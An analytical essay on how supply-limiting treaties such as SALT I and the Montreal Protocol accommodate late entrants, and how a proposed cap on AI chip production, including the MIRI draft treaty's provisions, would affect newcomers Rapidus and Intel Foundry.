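# How treaties that limit supply make room for latecomers, and what would carry over to new chipmakers

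## Why a production freeze weighs most on late entrants

A supply-limiting treaty caps how much of a good states may produce, consume, emit or hold. States have concluded such treaties for warships, missiles, nuclear weapons, greenhouse gases and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some require cuts, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did when it obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. Others freeze existing numbers, as the SALT I agreement of 1972 did for American and Soviet strategic missile launchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) refer to both agreements when looking for precedents for their draft treaty on artificial intelligence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

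A limit like SALT's takes the right to grow from every party, but it is much harder on a latecomer, meaning a state or firm whose output on the date chosen for the freeze is zero or far below what it plans or could reach. No treaty caps the output of AI chips. If states agreed on one, the most likely latecomers would include Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, and Intel Foundry, the Intel division that manufactures chips for other companies.

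### A freeze in numbers

Suppose that in the reference year, producer A makes 90 units of a good, B makes 10, and C makes none but has just finished a factory that could make 20 a year. These quantities are the producers' baselines, from which the treaty's limits are set. A freeze limits each producer to its baseline, so A may keep making 90 units and B may keep making 10, but C may not run its factory.

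Grandfathering extends the same logic to totals that change. Each producer receives a share of the permitted total in proportion to its past output:

permitted quantity = total permitted × (own baseline ÷ sum of all baselines)

With a total of 100, this formula reproduces the freeze. If the parties halve the total, A, B and C get 45, 5 and 0. If they raise it to 150, the amounts are 135, 15 and 0. C gets nothing at any total, because the formula multiplies by its baseline, which is zero. The formula also constrains B if it had planned to grow to 40, because B gets only a tenth of any total.

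Under the freeze, A gives up growth but keeps its plant, customers and income. It may even come out ahead, because if demand keeps rising while output cannot, the price rises and A collects nine tenths of the gain. C has paid for a factory and earns nothing from it. C's share also depends on the reference year. If the parties had chosen a year in which C's factory was running at full capacity, the baselines would have added up to 120 and C would have held a sixth of every later total. Producers who see a treaty coming therefore have reason to argue over the reference year and to rush out units before it ends.

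The burden on C is also a problem for A and B, because they usually cannot impose the limit and need C to sign. C has the least reason to sign, since outside the treaty it could run its factory and sell at a price that A and B have pushed up by limiting their own production.

### Six ways to make room

Negotiators have eased this problem with six devices:

- A grace period delays the limit for a class of parties, so that C could run its factory for some years before the limit binds it.
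- An allowance for unfinished plants lets a party count capacity that was still under construction on the baseline date.
- Payments cover a latecomer's incremental cost, the extra cost a party bears because it complies with the treaty.
- Access to the technology gives a party that renounces one use of it help with other, permitted uses.
- Differentiated targets set a looser limit for some parties than for others.
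- A new entrants' reserve holds back part of the capped total for producers that start after the baseline date, and a revisable quota works towards the same end more slowly, by reopening the shares at intervals.

The practical difference between them is who bears the burden. Suppose the parties want C to run its whole factory. They can let C produce its 20 units on top of the frozen total, or they can keep the total fixed and make room for those units by cutting A's and B's output proportionally.

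| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Growth allowance of 20 on top of the freeze | 90 | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| New entrants' reserve of 20 inside the frozen total | 72 | 8 | 20 | 100 |

The growth allowance lets a country exceed its baseline by a stated amount. It is easy to negotiate because it takes no quota from A or B, but it raises the total supply of the good the treaty limits by a fifth. The reserve keeps the total from rising, but A has to give up 18 units it already makes. An allowance for unfinished plants normally raises the total. A grace period raises it while it lasts, and permanently if C's eventual baseline reflects what it built up in the meantime. Differentiated targets may or may not raise the total, depending on whether another country accepts a tighter limit to offset C's looser one.

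Payments and access to technology compensate C without changing the quotas, so C's quota stays at zero. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on the draft AI treaty, Scher (2025) describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain of this kind, in which the nuclear states keep their weapons and the rest of the world goes without them but gets nuclear power as compensation. Such a bargain suits a treaty meant to keep new producers out altogether, but it offers less to a firm that has already built a factory to sell its output.

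Scher also warns against relying too heavily on the precedents. He compares the market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned, around $10 billion at the time, with the chip designer Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion in 2025. The comparison is loose, because one figure is the size of a market and the other is the value of one company's shares. Still, compensation that was affordable in the chemical industry could be far too expensive in the chip industry.

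### How an AI accelerator is made

Companies that sell AI accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI models, usually do not manufacture them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and AMD is its main rival among firms that sell accelerators on the open market. Both send their designs to a foundry, a company or division that manufactures chips designed by others.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds up the circuits layer by layer. Machines print a pattern on the surface with light, a step called lithography, etch material away or deposit more, then repeat the process. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The usual measure of a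 plant's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. The process node is the generation of the manufacturing method, labelled in nanometres. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area.

Once the circuits are complete, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Packaging then connects the logic die, which does the calculating, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that can supply data as fast as the logic die needs it. The packaged chips are then tested and assembled into servers.

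Very few firms can do the difficult parts of making advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of proposed AI treaties, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Notes to an earlier version of the draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, put TSMC's share of advanced logic for AI chips at around 90 per cent. Scher's guess, which he calls speculative, is that about three factories worldwide made all the logic dies for AI chips in 2025.

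A newcomer needs more than money to join this group. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* points out that a fabrication plant needs complete and qualified production lines, service engineers, spare parts and continual adjustment of the process. That adjustment happens while wafers are moving through the plant, so an idle chip plant would fall further behind for as long as the freeze lasted, whereas C's idle factory in the example would keep its value until the rules changed.

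The example's lopsided baselines are roughly right for this industry. Under a freeze on AI logic chips, TSMC would hold something like the 90. How little everyone else held would depend on what the parties chose to count. Intel makes its own processors in large numbers, so its baseline would be much larger if the parties counted all advanced wafers than if they counted only AI accelerators made for outside customers.

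### Present limits fall on buyers

The restrictions now in force concern who may buy or use AI chips. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule against Chinese use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for American export licences for such chips. The rule does not limit how many chips TSMC makes or Nvidia sells in total, and a chip that may not go to one customer can go to another.

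Diplomacy has not moved towards an output limit either. On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration by the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, on protecting AI supply chains. It covers smuggling, theft, economic coercion and the security of ports and networks (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Later that week President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would begin (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In the same appearance he promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States. In September he had rejected outright a slowdown in frontier AI development, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the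 United States and China might be unachievable (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026).

Controls on buyers matter for a later cap because they encourage latecomers. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," Trump said of China. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a similar account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy while they built a domestic supply chain that he judged to be many years behind. If he is right, a freeze at today's output would leave China in much the same position as Rapidus. A cap without room for latecomers would then be unacceptable to China, one of the two states any such treaty needs most.

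### Proposals to cap output

Researchers have drafted several treaties on AI, but most would not limit how many chips are produced. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals that set out concrete means of verification or enforcement. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it.

The word "cap" causes some confusion here because it can refer to a limit on computation or on chip production. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computation. That would limit how people use chips, and a new foundry could still operate as long as customers wanted chips for permitted work, whereas a production cap would stop it from making them.

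*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two proposals with a production cap. It would let governments halt very large training runs, and it lists production quotas among the legal tools, alongside export controls and licences. Rules set in advance would determine how many chips firms may produce and who may produce them, both of which matter to a latecomer.

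The other is the draft agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban the largest training runs and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

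Under Article VI, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the fabrication of its logic and memory to its installation in a declared data centre, and a plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Sales of AI chips within and between member states would carry a presumption of approval, but each sale of equipment for making them would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council would weigh the risk that the receiving state might divert the machines or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can supply chips for many. They particularly fear that a state will join, build up an industry and then withdraw.

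Paragraph 7 lets the Council "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips" to prevent a build-up of capacity that would let a state race ahead after leaving the treaty. The limits should allow for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". If monitoring proves infeasible, the commentary's harsher fallback is a ban on all new AI chips, with the acknowledged loss of whatever good those chips could have done.

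A limit that allowed only enough production to replace existing chips could be tighter than a freeze. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If a chip lasted five years (an assumption for illustration), replacing that stock would take about 4 million a year. But output has been growing, so the industry already makes more each year than this five-year average. Established producers would therefore have to cut back even before a newcomer asked them to cut further to make room for it.

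Article VI has no rule for dividing the permitted total among states or firms. It contains no baseline year, no reserve and no grace period. The Council could use the "modest expansion" as a reserve, but it would not be obliged to. Dividing the total by state would also be difficult because the largest producer is in Taiwan. The draft anticipates that Taiwan will adhere without signing, much as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

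The equipment clause might affect a latecomer sooner than the cap. It covers transfers within a member state as well as between states, so China could veto an American toolmaker's delivery to an Intel plant in the United States, and either country could veto the shipment of a lithography machine to Japan. The draft leaves trade in equipment for other advanced chips free among members, and some of the same processes make both AI chips and smartphone chips. A foundry might therefore be able to buy equipment to make smartphone chips and later apply to make AI accelerators, unless the annex that is to define AI chip equipment prevents this. Article VIII also restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI chips, and the coalition's technical body would have to decide whether that covers a newcomer's effort to master a node that TSMC already runs.

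The draft gives states a reason to join, because members may make and own AI chips under supervision while outsiders face a presumption of denial for both chips and machines. This matters a good deal to a state with factories in production. A state whose only advanced foundry had a quota of zero would gain less, because it could buy AI chips from its competitors but not make them.

Later work has concentrated on enforcement. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds its plan on the MIRI draft, lists close tracking of chip production as a key element, so that new chips reach only monitored data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty questions. They regard the small number of plants as an advantage because it makes them easy to watch and, in the worst case, to shut. Every successful newcomer would add to that number, so the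 treaty's inspectors have their own reason to prefer that latecomers stay out.

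## Rapidus and Intel Foundry as late entrants

Rapidus and Intel Foundry want to compete with TSMC for customers. Rapidus has never made a chip for sale. Intel has made its own processors for decades, but outside customers still buy very little of what its factories produce. A cap on AI chips would shut Rapidus out under almost any rules. Intel's position would depend on which chips the parties counted.

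### Rapidus: one plant, no commercial output

Japan's share of the world semiconductor market has fallen from about half in the 1980s to less than a tenth, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). Rapidus, set up in 2022, is the government's attempt to return Japan to making the most advanced chips. Its manufacturing process comes from IBM, which had developed a 2-nanometre chip and formed a partnership with Rapidus in December 2022. IBM left mass production to Rapidus, according to the Government of Japan (2024). More than 150 Rapidus engineers went to a research complex in Albany, New York, to learn the process, and about 80 of them later returned to transfer it to Japan (Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*).

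Rapidus brought its manufacturing process to IIM-1, its plant in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Construction of the plant began in September 2023. ASML delivered an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in December 2024, the pilot line started in April 2025, and by July Rapidus had a working prototype transistor. It has no other plant to fall back on if the process fails at Chitose.

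In a business plan for Japan's industry ministry, Rapidus proposed to begin production between October 2027 and March 2028. Output would start at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, Tom's Hardware reported. Rapidus needs that growth to survive because depreciation on a chip plant is the same whether the plant is full or half empty, and the company has said that its 2-nanometre chips could cost around ten times as much as Japan's current mainstream chips. A quota well below 25,000 wafers a month could therefore ruin Rapidus even if it allowed the plant to open.

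In November 2026 the Japan Times, citing people familiar with the work, reported that Rapidus was several months behind schedule because it had not yet produced working SRAM cells, the tiny memory circuits that modern processors contain by the million. It had needed them by the summer to be ready for mass production by March 2028. The same people said that Rapidus was still struggling to control dust in its cleanrooms (Hardwareluxx's *Probleme bei der SRAM-Fertigung*). Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, concludes that memory cells appear to be considerably harder for the company to build than individual transistors were. All of this rests on unnamed sources. Rapidus declined to discuss the technical problems and at that point stood by its schedule.

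On 3 December Rapidus announced a delay after all, but gave a different reason. Some cutting-edge chips will not enter mass production until the year ending March 2029 or later, though others will still arrive in the year ending March 2028, the broadcaster CNA reported. A spokesperson said that advances in AI had led potential customers to ask for more. Rapidus had hoped to meet all their requirements with one process design kit, the technical data a customer needs to design a chip for a particular process, but will now proceed in stages.

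The delayed chips are the high-performance ones for AI, according to Nikkei, as cited in ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026). DonanımHaber's *Beklenen oldu, Japonya'nın 2 nm çip üretim planı ertelendi* specifies chips for AI data centres, with a design kit due around 2028. It also says that the first chips off the line will go into products such as cars and robots. Nikkei expects only small volumes of these first chips, because the big orders will probably be for AI chips. If Nikkei is right, Rapidus will sell advanced chips for some time before it makes its first data-centre accelerator.

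Rapidus also has to find buyers. Chief executive Atsuyoshi Koike said in February 2026 that more than 60 companies were in talks and that about 10 had received preliminary prices. None had committed to a large order when Tom's Hardware reviewed the project later that year. Rapidus does have agreements with two small designers of AI chips, Tenstorrent and Esperanto. In October it announced partnerships with 17 companies that will help customers design chips, which Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital called progress but not yet evidence of commercial traction. An executive at one potential customer told Reuters that his company was hesitating because it could not go back to TSMC if it moved its orders to Rapidus and the move failed. A production cap would give such customers another reason to wait, since they could not be sure that Rapidus would have enough quota to fill their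 orders.

The Japanese state is carrying most of the risk in Rapidus. It plans to provide about ¥2.9 trillion in total, and the $15 billion often quoted in the press covers only research and development support. The total includes equity investments of ¥100 billion in a funding round that closed in February 2026 and ¥150 billion in June (Argus Media, *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project*, 2026). In the February round, 32 companies, including Canon, Fujitsu, NTT, SoftBank, Sony and Toyota, added ¥167.6 billion (Jacobs, *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*, 2026).

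The Japanese government is now Rapidus's largest shareholder. Most of its shares carry no votes, so it holds only about 11.5 per cent of the voting rights, but the shares would convert into a stake of roughly 60 per cent if the company's performance deteriorated. A "golden share" also lets the government veto major decisions, including technology partnerships. Rapidus needs roughly ¥5 trillion to reach stable 2-nanometre production and is seeking about ¥1 trillion in private equity and more than ¥2 trillion in other private financing. The industry ministry is considering a guarantee on ¥550 billion of loans. If a treaty later left half the plant's capacity idle, Japanese taxpayers would bear much of the loss.

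### Intel Foundry: large factories, few outside customers

Intel Foundry took in $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 58 per cent more than a year earlier (Intel (2026)). Almost all of it came from other parts of Intel. Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions to calculate its group revenue. If the foundry made all of those sales, outside customers paid it about $0.4 billion, or 6 per cent of its revenue.

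The second-quarter figure is firmer. External revenue was $293 million out of $5.8 billion, or 5 per cent, as Intel's chief financial officer told investors (Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). That amount includes assembly and testing as well as wafer-making, according to Intel's filing. External revenue for the first half of 2026 rose to $467 million, from $53 million a year earlier, according to the filing quoted by LaPedus (2026), in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*.

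Intel Foundry's operating loss was $1.9 billion in the third quarter, down from $2.3 billion a year earlier (Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026)). LaPedus puts the division's losses from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026 at $28 billion. Intel credits the recent improvement to shorter production cycles and better yields (the share of chips on each wafer that work).

Unlike Rapidus, Intel already makes PC and server processors on a new process, 18A, its most advanced node in volume production. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said in November that 18A's yield had reached roughly 70 per cent, after what he called "horrible" figures when he took over in March 2025 (ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026)). 18A-P, an improved version for outside customers as well as Intel's own products, entered risk production in June 2026, the stage at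 which a manufacturer runs small volumes to find and fix defects.

Intel's next process, 14A, should reach risk production in the second half of 2027 and high volumes in 2028. Intel has made that commitment with its own products in mind. In September the chief financial officer, Dave Zinsner, said he had "conviction" about winning outside customers for 14A but did not announce any (van Gerven, 2026, *Intel signals external customer wins for 14A foundry process*).

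Intel is also increasing 18A production at Fab 52 in Arizona and installing equipment next door in Fab 62. In Ireland, it is expanding Fab 24 to make more server processors on an older process, Intel 3, with the extra capacity due by the end of 2027. Its large complex in Ohio is still under construction, and Intel is looking for ways to finish it sooner. The company expects to spend about $20 billion on plants and equipment in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* (2026).

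Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A at a conference in Austin on 18 November 2026, and Intel's technology chief later said that the customer had chosen 18A-P. Intel has not disclosed who the customer is or how much it ordered. On the same day as Tan's announcement, Intel named Microsoft as a customer for EMIB, a packaging technology that connects several dies.

Everything else about Intel's customers is unconfirmed. Press reports in May said that Apple was close to a deal for Intel to make some of the chips in its devices, and an analyst has suggested Nvidia as another possible customer (Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*). In October 2025 the trade press reported that Intel would make Microsoft's Maia 2 AI chip on 18A or 18A-P, which Intel neither confirmed nor denied. The customer's identity would matter a great deal under a cap on AI accelerators,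 because an order for Maia 2 would soon give Intel some output to count towards a baseline, while an order for an Apple device would add nothing.

The US government also took a 10 per cent stake in Intel in August 2025, and Nvidia then invested $5 billion. The government would therefore be negotiating over the output of a company it partly owns.

### How the definition decides who is late

If the parties based their limits on 2026 output, Rapidus would get nothing under any definition of output, because it has run only test wafers. Intel's baseline could be very large or close to zero, depending on the definition.

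| What the parties cap | Intel Foundry's baseline | Rapidus's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All advanced logic wafers | Large, mostly PC and server processors | Zero |
| All processors for AI data centres | Large, because server processors count | Zero |
| AI accelerators only | Small | Zero |
| AI accelerators for outside customers only | No confirmed output | Zero |

The boundary between an AI chip and an ordinary processor is open to argument. AI data centres need general-purpose processors as well as accelerators, and Intel sells many of them. Zinsner attributed about 70 per cent of Intel's second-quarter revenue to its "AI-driven businesses". Yet NDTV Profit's *Intel's Rosy Results Still Leave Questions About Customers* points out that Intel does not lead in AI-specific chips. Its new data-centre graphics processor was still upcoming in October, and Tan has said that its custom-chip business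 will move into accelerators "eventually". Intel could therefore present itself as a major AI supplier when the parties measured baselines and as a newcomer when they granted concessions.

A cap on all advanced wafers would suit Intel better than a cap on accelerators, if each producer could decide what to make within its limit. Intel already moves capacity between products. It plans to convert part of its Oregon operations from 18A wafers for PC processors to Intel 3 wafers for servers, because PC sales are weak and server demand is strong. Under a broad cap, it could enter the accelerator business by making fewer PC chips. It would not need a growth allowance or a reserve, but it would still need a suitable process and customers.

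TSMC could do the same with wafers it now uses for smartphone chips. The number of AI accelerators could then keep rising while the total number of wafers stayed the same, which would defeat the purpose of the treaty. To prevent this, the parties would have to cap accelerators directly, either instead of capping total wafers or as a separate limit within that cap. The production limit in the MIRI draft applies to AI chips, so it is already close to such a cap. But Intel would have its strongest claim to be a latecomer under a direct cap on accelerators.

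Even the broad cap would hurt Intel if the parties froze output at the 2026 level. Its factories cannot meet current demand for server processors, and output from the equipment now going into Fab 62 would not count toward the baseline. Intel could use its existing quota as it liked but would get no additional quota for the new plant. It would still be much better off than a company that could not open at all, because it would only have to postpone an expansion.

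For Rapidus, the reference year matters more than the definition. If production starts on schedule, Rapidus would have some advanced wafers to count at a baseline date in early 2028 but, according to Nikkei, no AI data-centre chips. Those would enter a baseline in fiscal 2028, which begins in April 2028, at the earliest. A broad definition would therefore make Rapidus an established producer sooner than a narrow one would, but with a small share, because the company expects to start at 6,000 wafers a month and its first products may sell in limited numbers.

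The parties would also have to decide whether to measure capacity or output. A plant with equipment for 25,000 wafers a month and orders for 10,000 would have a baseline of 25,000 if they measured capacity and 10,000 if they measured output. Measuring capacity would help Rapidus if it finished its plant before it found customers. But it would also reward any company that rushed to install machines before the reference date, even if there was no demand for the chips.

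The parties would also have to decide whether quotas belong to companies or to states. TSMC has a joint venture at Kumamoto in southern Japan, where the first plant makes older chips and a second, due around 2028, is meant to make 3-nanometre ones. If the parties counted production by territory, those 3-nanometre wafers could eventually give Japan an advanced-logic baseline even if Rapidus had produced nothing. Tokyo could then move some of that quota from TSMC to Rapidus. The same rule would credit Intel's Irish output to Ireland rather than the United States. Company quotas would avoid these results but would leave Rapidus with a baseline of zero.

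### Latecomers with rich governments behind them

Negotiators wrote most of the treaty concessions for latecomers with developing countries in mind. Those countries had contributed little to the problem, used little of the restricted good and often could not afford the alternatives. Rapidus and Intel also have less of the restricted business than they want, but they have little else in common with those countries. Japan has committed trillions of yen to Rapidus alone. Intel completed a $23 billion share offering in 2026 and had about $30 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Neither Japan nor the United States could plausibly argue that it needed help from poorer treaty members to bear the cost of a cap.

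Compensation might also fail to give Japan what it wants from Rapidus. The government is paying for a domestic source of advanced chips partly because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the current supply. In June the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called the project "a national undertaking that must succeed". Paying Japan to leave the plant idle would cover the investment, but Japan would depend on Taiwan as much as before. Guaranteed deliveries from other members might address part of that concern, if Japan trusted the guarantee to hold in a crisis.

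Rapidus already has IBM's process, a lithography machine from ASML and access to a pilot line at the Belgian research institute imec, so, unlike a developing country, it does not need a treaty to gain access to technology. It would need the treaty to preserve that access while it completed its plant and prepared the next process.

Intel would also have more influence over the rules than Rapidus. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would have a seat on the council that sets production limits, while Japan would have to ask others to make room for Rapidus. The US government might support Japan, an ally, but it would have a financial interest in Intel's share of the same limited total.

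China would complicate any exception for Rapidus or Intel. If the parties gave extra quota to every producer with a low baseline and a factory under construction, Chinese chipmakers could claim it too. If they reserved the extra quota for developing countries, Rapidus and Intel would get none. To include those two companies but exclude Chinese ones, the parties would need some other criterion, and China would have to accept it.

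## The grace period for developing countries in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best-known rule for deciding who counts as a latecomer, and that rule would exclude both Japan and the United States. The treaty limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put into refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. For most parties, the limits were based on their 1986 levels. Developing countries accounted for about 12 per cent of world consumption that year, according to figures in UNEP's *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption* (1990), but they expected to need many more refrigerators. Article 5 gave them a ten-year grace period.

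### Who qualifies, and for what

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the treaty's secretariat. UNEP's *Article 5*, the text now in force, sets two conditions that a party has to meet to qualify for the grace period.

To qualify for the grace period, a country must be a developing country. The parties defined the term by listing 130 countries at their first meeting in 1989. The list included China and India, as well as South Korea, Singapore and Kuwait, but not Japan or the United States.

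To qualify for the grace period, a developing country must also have consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) listed in Annex A. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. A country could meet this condition on the day the treaty took effect for it or at any time before 1999, so one that used too much could still qualify by cutting back. Malaysia and Singapore were above the limit in early 1990. By the late 1990s they had fallen well below it, and UNEP's *Information Provided by the Parties in Accordance with Article 7* (2002) lists both as Article 5 parties.

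A country that qualifies may delay each limit by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". Its consumption may grow in the meantime, but only up to the same 0.3 kilograms per person. When the delay ends, the country gets a baseline of its own:

baseline = the lower of (average yearly consumption in 1995–97) and (0.3 kg × population)

The words "basic domestic needs" were meant to stop developing countries from using the delay to build up an export industry, but India still exported CFCs. In 1995–97 it produced an average of 22,600 tonnes a year, weighted for ozone damage, and consumed 6,700, so its net exports were about 70 per cent of its output. Some of those exports may have met the basic needs of other developing countries.

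The grace period also benefited established producers. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) initially let them exceed their own limits by up to 10 per cent of their 1986 output to supply developing countries covered by Article 5. Until 1997, Article 5 set a baseline for those countries' consumption but not for their production. A country without a CFC factory could therefore buy more CFCs, and established producers could sell them. A similar grace period for chips would let Japan buy more AI accelerators from TSMC but would not help Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker.

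### Two routes to zero

The parties' schedules for CFCs, as UNEP's *Annex A* gives them, apply to both production and consumption:

| Step | Other parties | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50 per cent cut | – | January 2005 |
| 75 per cent cut | January 1994 | – |
| 85 per cent cut | – | January 2007 |
| Phase-out, with possible exemptions for essential uses | January 1996 | January 2010 |

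Developing countries' deadline for freezing CFC use was ten years after that of developed countries, but their deadline for ending it was 14 years later. In London in 1990, the parties agreed that developed countries would end CFC use by 2000 and developing countries by 2010. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the developed countries' deadline from 2000 to 1996, according to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. The developing countries covered by Article 5 kept their 2010 deadline.

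The first version of the treaty, from 1987, required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, not a full phase-out. UNEP's *Article 5* already included the ten-year delay, the ceiling and the 1995–97 baseline. A developing country would therefore have had a permanent allowance of half its baseline, and every tonne it added before 1997 would have raised that allowance.

China and India had not joined this version by May 1990. Both joined within about two years of the London meeting, which replaced the permanent allowance with a common end point of zero. But the same meeting also created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs, and UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* explicitly tied their ability to comply to that money and to access to technology. It is therefore hard to tell how much the grace period contributed to China's and India's decisions to join.

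### How generous the ceiling was

The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person would have allowed a country of one billion people to consume 300,000 tonnes a year. That was about a quarter of the roughly 1.14 million tonnes of CFCs and halons that the world reportedly produced in 1986. World consumption that year was about 0.24 kilograms per person before weighting, so the negotiators were allowing developing countries to reach roughly the world average.

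China and India never came close. UNEP's 1990 report has no separate figures for them, but it counts both among the developing countries outside the treaty, which together consumed 95,000 tonnes in 1986. A decade later, their average consumption was still far below 300,000 tonnes:

| Weighted tonnes a year, 1995–97 | CFCs | Halons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57,819 | 34,187 | 92,005 |
| India | 6,681 | 448 | 7,129 |

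China had more than 1.2 billion people by then, so its actual ceiling was above 360,000 tonnes, of which it used about a quarter. India used less than 3 per cent of its ceiling. South Korea, at about 0.27 kilograms per person, was one of the few countries near the limit.

Countries lost their unused allowance when the freeze came in 1999, because each baseline was the lower of the two figures. China could not keep an unused right to 360,000 tonnes. This limited the damage a generous ceiling could do to the ozone layer, but it also rewarded countries for using more in the three baseline years. By 2002 seven parties, six of them Article 5 parties, had asked to revise the data behind one or more of their baselines. Many governments had poor records, so such a request does not show that a country had inflated its figures. Sixteen Article 5 parties had not reported enough data for UNEP to calculate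 a baseline for CFCs and halons.

### Trade rules against outsiders

Article 4 restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, which discouraged developing countries from staying out to avoid its limits. From 1990 parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. They also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those products from non-parties.

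The parties agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to countries outside the treaty and to give no new subsidies, credits or guarantees for exports of equipment that would help those countries produce the chemicals. The parties had a further reason to comply because, from 1993, an exporter could no longer subtract sales of the chemicals to those countries when it calculated its consumption, so the sales counted against its own limit.

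The countries that had joined by May 1990 accounted for 99 per cent of the 1986 production that UNEP had on record, which did not include Chinese production. A country that stayed out would therefore have had few places to buy CFCs and would have had to build its own industry with little foreign help. It would also have lost its best export markets for refrigerators. If it joined, it could buy the CFCs it needed and increase its consumption for another decade.

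Membership rose from 56 states and the European Economic Community in May 1990 to 183 parties in October 2002. The trade rules probably helped, but the grace period and the new fund were available at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the membership figures how much each contributed.

A country outside the Montreal Protocol could still trade with members if a meeting of the parties found that it was fully complying with the limits. A chip treaty could use a similar clause for Taiwan, which may be unable to sign, provided China accepted it. The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them. This ban could have covered electronics, because manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent, but the parties decided that it was not feasible. Members of a chip treaty would face the same difficulty if they tried to exclude software or services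 that outsiders had produced with unlicensed AI chips.

### What happened during the delay

Developing countries' CFC consumption rose at first. Down To Earth's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* reported in the early 1990s that it had increased by 39 per cent, from 18,791 to 26,193 tonnes. This increase was equal to only 2 per cent of the reduction in industrialised countries. The figures left out China and India, which had only recently joined and had not yet reported.

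Production then shifted towards the latecomers as the established producers closed their plants. The parties that reported for 1997 produced 157,620 weighted tonnes of CFCs, according to UNEP, down about 85 per cent from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986. The Article 5 countries' own figures for 1997 add up to about 110,000 tonnes, or roughly 70 per cent of that year's total. China alone made 50,000 tonnes.

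Many developing countries started to cut long before they had to. The freeze took effect in 1999, and the first reduction was not due until 2005. By 2001, CFC consumption was already below its baseline by 41 per cent in Brazil, 52 per cent in Mexico, 81 per cent in Turkey and 27 per cent in South Korea. Brazil, which had produced 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the baseline period, reported no production.

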